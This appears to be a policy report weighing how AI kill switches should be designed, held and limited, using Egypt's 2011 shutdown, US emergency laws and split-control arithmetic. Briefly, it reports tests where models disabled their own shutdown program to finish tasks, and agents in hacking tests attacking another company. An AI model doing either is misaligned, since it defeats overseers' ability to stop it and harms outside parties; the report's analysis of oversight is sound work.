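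An authority that orders companies to use their own switches is a less attractive target than a single shutdown mechanism. An attacker with a forged order would have to deceive each company separately, and company staff could telephone the authority to check the order. The risk of attack is therefore a good reason to avoid a single mechanism, but only a modest reason to avoid a single authority.

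Abuse by the switch's legitimate holder is harder to prevent because the holder doesn't need to break in. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, notes that Anthropic lost its models in June soon after a corporate complaint, even though the government had reviewed Fable 5 before launch. R Street, a free-market think tank, asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use "every time a vulnerability surfaces", no matter who reports it. Such a switch would let companies get a competitor's product shut down by reporting a vulnerability.

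Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, replies that the June order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, and that people should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He may be right about the motive, but customers in allied countries still lost the models, and the next order might be given for a worse reason.

A better reply is that the US government has already used such a power without a law designed for it. Congress could limit the power to stated dangers and give courts a quick way to review each order. To reduce the risk of abuse, the law would also have to stop officials from using export controls for the same purpose, or it would only add a second switch. But Ryoji Morii, founder of the company Insynergy, warns in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* that if too many people share the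 authority, nobody may be able to use it when it matters.

The danger of abuse is therefore reason enough to reject a master switch with open-ended powers. It is a weaker objection to a narrow switch, because the alternative is the kind of improvised order that Anthropic received.

### False confidence

A government or company with a kill switch might neglect prevention. Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia argues in *AI kill switch no silver bullet* that "big red button" thinking undermines accountability. He would give each agent only the access it needs, make named people responsible for it, and keep the kill switch as a last resort. Guccione agrees that a switch would not make AI secure by itself but says it would set an emergency baseline for developers to meet.

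Popovski's warning is sound, but it is a reason to limit agents as well as have a switch. Regular drills would also help, because officials would learn what the switch cannot stop.

In controlled tests, some models have altered or disabled the program meant to shut them down so that they could finish a task, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). An AI system trained to complete tasks may therefore treat a shutdown as an obstacle, so developers should keep the switch on equipment and accounts that the system cannot change. The tests do not prove that a model wants to survive or that it could stop an engineer from cutting the power. They also give no reason to prefer a master switch to a local one, since a model with access to either could interfere with it.

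### Many local switches

Organisations could each control their own agents instead of building one large switch. In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike launched AI Kill Switch. Cybernews reports that a customer's security team can use it to end an agent's run, prevent the agent from restarting and cut off its access to the organisation's network. Like Nvidia's Sentry and MuleSoft's tool, the product works inside the organisation that installs it. A hospital could use it to stop its own agent, but not an agent attacking the hospital from another company's computers.

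Local switches have important advantages. A false trip affects only one organisation, whose staff usually know what the agent was doing and what depends on it. An attacker who takes over one customer's switch does not gain control of the others. Customers can also buy a local switch without waiting for a new law or an agreement between competitors.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than "knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterward what it did". Mitiga sells services for investigating attacks, so it benefits from this view, but OpenAI's experience supports his claim. OpenAI's staff could stop agents in June and July, but they dismissed an accurate alert and later took a week to discover that their agents had attacked Hugging Face.

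Some ordinary security measures make it easier to find the agent that needs to be stopped. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises companies to list all their agents, divide them into small groups and give each workload its own identity. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular also recommends sending agents' requests through a gateway, where monitors can look for sudden bursts of activity, unusually large downloads or repeated permission denials. Staff could then see which agent had made a suspicious request and revoke its access without stopping the others.

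Many organisations are not ready to stop their own AI agents. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to stop an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, and one survey may not represent organisations in general. Even so, a government that relied entirely on local switches would need to check that important companies had them and knew how to use them.

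Parnes's criticism applies even more strongly to a master switch, because whoever held it would be further from the evidence than a company's own staff. But a central authority might notice a connection that each company had missed, if the companies shared what they knew.

### Local switches with one coordinating authority

A middle course would leave the switches with developers, cloud companies and customers but give one authority the job of coordinating them. It could work as follows:

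1. Companies report serious incidents to the authority within hours.
2. The authority compares the reports and asks every developer whether it is running agents that match.
3. It orders the company that controls the agents to make the narrowest stop that would work.
4. It checks that the agents have stopped and warns other companies about stolen keys or programs left running.

In July, Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion to this authority without knowing who was behind it. The authority could then have asked every leading developer whether it was running hacking tests. OpenAI was running such tests, and its staff had already seen agents probing its research network. They might have connected that probing to the intrusion during the attack instead of a week after it ended.

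That would have required prompt reports over a weekend, when Hugging Face itself was slow to respond. Even under California's proposed 24-hour limit for reporting imminent catastrophes, a report could have arrived a full day into an attack that lasted less than three days.

The authority would also depend on each company's preparation. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School described a kill switch to Hall as "an ecosystem of actions" to stop, isolate or safely degrade an AI system, and said companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making it work. An order sent in minutes would achieve little if the company needed hours to find its agents. The authority should therefore be able to require drills and inspect the results, so that it can find out which switches fail before an emergency.

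The coordinating authority would itself be a master switch if its orders were binding, but it would be safer than a mechanism that cut everyone off at once. If one company's switch broke, the others would still work. Most mistaken orders would stop only one set of agents, so hospitals and banks could move to another supplier. The authority still could not withdraw published weights, and foreign developers might ignore its orders.

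It would also be slower than a single mechanism, which could matter if dangerous agents were spreading through several companies within minutes. Lawmakers could prepare for that by letting the authority order every affected developer to stop at the same time, if it had strong evidence that the danger had reached more than one of them and that narrower stops would fail. The order should expire after a short period unless the authority renewed it with fresh evidence. No incident has yet required such an order, so lawmakers could leave the power out for now. But if an incident did require one, officials would probably improvise, as they did in June, this time while shutting down several companies at once.

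## Who should hold a master switch and under what rules

The power to stop several developers' models could belong to the developers, a minister or government department, an independent regulator, a court or an international body. The table compares these options, using judgements based on the cases so far.

| Holder | Knowledge | Speed | Conflict of interest | Legitimacy | Exposure to pressure |
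|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best | Minutes, if staff act | Loses sales and research time | Weak | Investors, managers and rivals |
| Minister or department | Mostly second-hand | Hours | May have a dispute with the company | Strong at home | Party leaders and lobbyists |
| Independent regulator | Good, if it tests models | Hours, or less with duty staff | Relies on companies for information | Moderate | Budget cuts and dismissal |
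| Court | Poor | Days to months | Very little | Strong on questions of law | Low where judges are independent |
| International body | Whatever members share | Days or longer | Members may want to restrain rivals | Broad among members | Powerful members |

Developers know their systems best, but they lose money whenever they stop one. A committee of competing developers would have a further conflict of interest, because each could gain by stopping a competitor's model. IT Brew asks who should be able to stop a model that is part of business software, the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer. The customer is the better choice when the fault is in its own agent, but only the developer can withdraw a faulty model from everyone.

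A minister answers to voters, which matters if an order would disrupt the whole economy. But a minister's government may have a quarrel with the company. Before the June order, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let it use Claude in autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that the blacklisting was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound. The finding gives companies a reason to doubt that a minister is acting only on the evidence, though it doesn't prove that the Commerce Department had the same motive in June.

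An independent regulator can employ engineers to test models before release, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with both of Anthropic's models. The regulator doesn't sell products or run for election. But it can grow too close to the companies it oversees, and a president who can dismiss its head can make it act like a government department.

Courts are the most independent holders but too slow to give emergency orders, so they are better suited to reviewing them. An international body could reach companies in several countries, but only after its members agreed. Sharing the power could still lower the risk of a lasting harmful regime, which Barnett and Scher rate as medium under a shared off switch and high if the United States took control of AI worldwide.

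For an order to one company, the independent regulator is the best of the five. Mike Litvinenko, who runs the company Eximion, made a similar suggestion to TechRound. Developers would keep their own emergency stops, but a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight would hold the formal power. An order to the whole industry would do too much damage to leave to the head of one regulator.

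### A wartime power over communications

Governments had emergency powers over communications networks long before anyone proposed an emergency switch for AI. The US Communications Act of 1934 let the president close or take over radio stations during a war or other national emergency. The Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Director, Office of Government Reports* (1941) advised that the president could already take control of radio stations, almost six months before the United States entered the Second World War. Congress extended the power to wire communications in January 1942, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*.

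The wire power has tighter limits. The president must proclaim a state or threat of war, and the power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. Congress can end it sooner by a resolution that doesn't need the president's signature, although a 1983 Supreme Court ruling casts doubt on such provisions. The president still decides whether a threat of war exists. The law that grants the power is still in force, so a president could arguably use it to disconnect a data centre without any new AI law.

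In June 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill to let the president order emergency measures during a catastrophic cyberattack. Opponents called it an "internet kill switch". The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee replied in *Myth vs. Reality* (2010) that a wartime law already gave the president "nearly unchecked authority". In his statement on *S. 3480, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, Lieberman said the bill offered a scalpel instead of a sledgehammer.

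Critics had good reasons to want more precise limits. Free Press (2011), a media campaign group, said the bill defined an emergency vaguely and lacked effective checks. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011) notes that the bill gave no examples of the "critical infrastructure" it covered. According to eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'*, the draft also stopped companies from contesting in court whether their systems belonged in that category. The trade group CCIA pointed out that the bill did not curb the president's broader wartime power, so the president would have had both that power and the new one.

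### Egypt's shutdown

On the evening of 27 January 2011, two days after mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began, Egypt's government made companies cut off text messages and nearly all internet access. Mobile phone calls stopped the next day. The internet returned on 2 February, and Mubarak left office nine days later.

Ramadan (2018), in *Isolation.. The cutting of communication during the January 2011 revolution*, traces the legal basis for the shutdown to a 2003 law that let the state take over networks in a disaster, during a mobilisation, or in "any other situations related to national security". Officials could apply that last phrase to almost anything. Companies obeyed because they feared losing their licences or being prosecuted.

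The Egyptian government had rehearsed in 2008 and 2010, and the switch worked, but the protests grew. *Not Like an Egyptian* (2011), a student note in the Texas Law Review, says the loss of social media brought more people onto the streets of Cairo.

The shutdown also stopped people from calling ambulances. Ramadan cites a rights group's complaint about an 18-year-old who was shot in the chest on 28 January. His friends could not call for help, and he bled for an hour and a half before they reached a hospital. One internet provider, Noor, stayed connected until 31 January because it carried stock-exchange data. Officials had evidently considered which services to protect, and they protected share trading but not emergency calls.

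In May 2011, after Mubarak had fallen, a court fined him, his prime minister and his interior minister a total of 540 million Egyptian pounds for the shutdown. Masaar's *Fining the president, prime minister, and minister of interior* puts the total at 340 million and quotes the court as saying that the shutdown decision aimed "at protecting the regime and its head". In March 2018, a higher court cancelled the fines and accepted that the shutdown had protected national security.

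The first ruling came four months after people had needed ambulances, too late to help them, and the men responsible had already lost power. A leader who expects to stay in office has little reason to fear such a review.

### The limits Congress considered after Egypt

Three weeks after Egypt's shutdown began, the three senators introduced a revised bill. It stated that no federal official could shut down the internet, even under the wartime law. Collins described its other limits in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2011):

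- The president could declare an emergency only if an actual or imminent cyberattack would disrupt vital systems and cause a catastrophe.
- Any measure had to be "the least disruptive means feasible".
- A declaration would last 30 days, and the president would need approval from Congress to go beyond 120 days.
- Officials could not choose which systems to cover solely because of speech that the Constitution protects.
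- Owners could go to court if they thought the government had wrongly included their systems.

The committee expected officials to judge a catastrophe partly by numbers, such as more than 2,500 prompt deaths or more than $25 billion of economic harm in the first year.

The bill died in the Senate (LegiScan, *US SB413*, 2011), so the wartime power kept its looser limits. Opponents who defeat a narrow AI kill switch could likewise leave existing powers with looser limits, so a new AI law should restrict the wartime power as well as export controls.

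Officials should also have to say which powers they think they have, because nobody can challenge or repeal a power that the government won't identify. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, complained in 2011 that the administration had declined to name the laws it was relying on for cyber emergencies, apart from the 1934 Act.

### Requiring several people to agree

Under split control, a switch works only if several members of a group agree to use it. The internet's domain name system, which turns names into the numerical addresses computers use, relies on this arrangement. A secret root key signs the system's top level so that computers can verify it.

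Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), three of seven officers must take part to activate the key. The officers come from separate organisations unaffiliated with the bodies that run the root. If the equipment fails, five of the seven holders of recovery shares can together restore access to the backups.

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* says the officers usually meet four times a year. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), members of the internet community attend as witnesses, and the device holding the key can destroy it if someone tampers with the hardware. The policy sets the PIN on every smartcard to 11223344 and publishes it, so security depends on the separate cardholders, the locked facilities and the witnesses.

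The US military applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. A US Air Force instruction generally requires at least two authorised people at any operation with a weapon, and they must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that the two launch keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both. The second official for an AI switch would likewise need to be able to judge the evidence, because otherwise they would provide little check on the first.

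The two-person rule covers the people who handle nuclear weapons, but the US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. Splitting control among staff therefore does little to restrain a leader they all have to obey.

### Three out of five

Suppose five people hold a master switch and any three of them can order a stop. In an emergency, each has a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable. Each also has a 5 per cent chance of being corrupted, meaning that they would approve an unjustified order. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least three people are unreachable is:

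10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The three terms cover exactly three, four and five unreachable holders, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose three and four holders from the five. A necessary stop would therefore fail about 0.12 per cent of the time. An unjustified stop needs at least three corrupted holders, so it has the same probability. With a single holder, each kind of failure would happen 5 per cent of the time.

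| Rule | Chance of an unjustified stop | Chance that a necessary stop fails |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Any one of five | 22.6 per cent | Under 0.001 per cent |
| Any two of five | 2.3 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| Any three of five | 0.12 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| Any four of five | 0.003 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| All five | Under 0.001 per cent | 22.6 per cent |

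A corrupted holder might also refuse a justified order, for example to protect a favoured company. If every corrupted holder did this, a necessary stop would fail about 0.8 per cent of the time under the three-of-five rule, compared with nearly 10 per cent for a single holder.

### When the holders fail together

These figures are too optimistic if the same pressure affects several holders. Suppose each still has a 5 per cent chance of corruption, but two of those percentage points come from a single event that corrupts all five, such as a threat from a president who can dismiss them. An unjustified stop is then possible about 2 per cent of the time, 17 times as often as before.

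A committee of ministers and security chiefs decided on Egypt's shutdown. The interior minister said that nobody objected to his proposal and that the committee took no formal vote. Its members all served the same president, so the committee provided little more protection than one person would have.

A single event can also make all the holders unreachable at once. In April 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic was restricting travel, IANA updated its policy on making extra signatures in advance in case the officers could not hold later ceremonies. A cyberattack on telephone networks could cut off all the holders of an AI switch during the emergency they were appointed to handle.

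The holders of a master switch should have different employers, and different bodies should appoint them. They should also have more than one way to communicate and more than one source of evidence, since honest holders can all believe the same false report. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) describes a comparable safeguard for American weapons in NATO countries. US custodians transfer a weapon to an allied unit only after receiving a valid order through two channels.

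### What split control costs in speed

An order that needs three of five holders can't take effect until the third agrees. If the five would respond after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 90 minutes, the order takes 20 minutes. A duty officer who could act alone might need only 5 minutes. At $100,000 of harm a minute, the figure in the earlier example, the extra 15 minutes would cost $1.5 million. The delay would be longer if the holders wanted to discuss the evidence.

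The root key's ceremonies are a poor model in this respect, because IANA's policy allows 30 days to arrange one. The nuclear two-person rule is more flexible, because staff may depart from it when an emergency immediately threatens people or a weapon's security, according to President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*.

An AI switch could have a similar exception. One duty officer at the regulator could order a narrow stop at a single company for a few hours, but extending the order or applying it to several companies would need approval from three of the five holders. A corrupt duty officer could then harm only one company, and only for a short time.

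### Rules for giving an order

A law should set out the trigger in writing so that companies and judges can check an order against it. For a narrow order, the trigger could be conduct that records can confirm, such as an agent using stolen credentials. An order to the whole industry should require evidence of imminent catastrophe. Stopping every leading model should require a far higher threshold than stopping one, so the two figures Collins cited in 2011, each 250 times the corresponding threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, are a possible starting point.

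Orders should also escalate in steps, because officials can take a mild step early, when the evidence is too weak to justify a severe one. They might begin by revoking an agent's credentials, then pause the developer's other agents, then withdraw the model. The 2010 cybersecurity bill would have let owners propose other ways to meet the threat and use them once an official approved. An AI developer could have the same right, as long as it obeyed the original order until the regulator accepted its alternative.

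Essential services need protection because a shutdown can hurt people whom the AI incident would never have reached. Relying on the fallbacks that hospitals need anyway would be safer than exempting hospitals from an order, because a dangerous agent might keep working through a copy of its model that officials had left running for a hospital. Activists in Cairo similarly used Noor's surviving connection to send out news.

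### Rules while a model is off

Each order should expire after a set time, so that officials must produce fresh evidence to keep a model off. The 30 days in the 2011 bill would be too long, since the entire June shutdown lasted 18 days. An order from the three-of-five group might last three days, which would give engineers time to look for the cause.

Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the law should require a judge to hear any objection before that limit runs out, because a company that wins after a month may already have lost its customers. The judge would need access to secret evidence and a technical adviser who works for neither side.

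Users should learn immediately that an order has taken effect, what it covers and when it expires, so they can move their work elsewhere. After Egypt's internet shutdown, *Internet Providers in Egypt*, by the business and human rights organisation IHRB, argued that a company facing such an order should ask for written instructions and reasons, tell its customers the legal basis and give them enough warning. For AI, the notice should go out at the same time as the stop, because an earlier warning could give an attacker or an agent time to prepare.

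### Rules for afterwards

Compensation makes the government bear some of the cost of its mistakes, and companies may be more willing to report an incident if a mistaken shutdown would not ruin them. Under the US wartime law, the government pays owners when it uses or controls their equipment. An owner who disputes the amount receives 75 per cent of it and can sue for the rest. But the law does not guarantee compensation if the president only closes a facility.

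An AI law should compensate companies and their customers when a reviewer finds that an order was unjustified, but it should not pay a developer whose negligence caused the danger. The 2010 bill also gave owners limited protection from lawsuits over emergency measures, and an AI developer would need similar protection from lawsuits by customers who lost service because it obeyed an order.

Independent testers should run the drills, because the holders and companies have an interest in reporting success. IANA requires everyone with a recovery share to prove once a year that they still have it. Egypt's rehearsals are a warning that practice can also make an abusive order easier to carry out. So besides sending forged orders, testers should sometimes have a real holder give an order without a valid trigger, to see whether staff refuse it.

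The authority should publish every order, the evidence for it and the result of any review. Outsiders could then notice if one company kept receiving orders or if most orders were mistaken. The authority could withhold details of a security flaw until a fix was ready.

People who had no part in the shutdown order should decide whether to restart the model. Those who ordered the stop may not want to admit a mistake, and the developer wants its product back. When an order is about to expire, a separate official could check whether the developer has fixed the fault, then either let the order lapse or ask the switch holders to renew it. The model could also return in stages, starting with ordinary questions and answers and ending with agents that can access other companies' systems.
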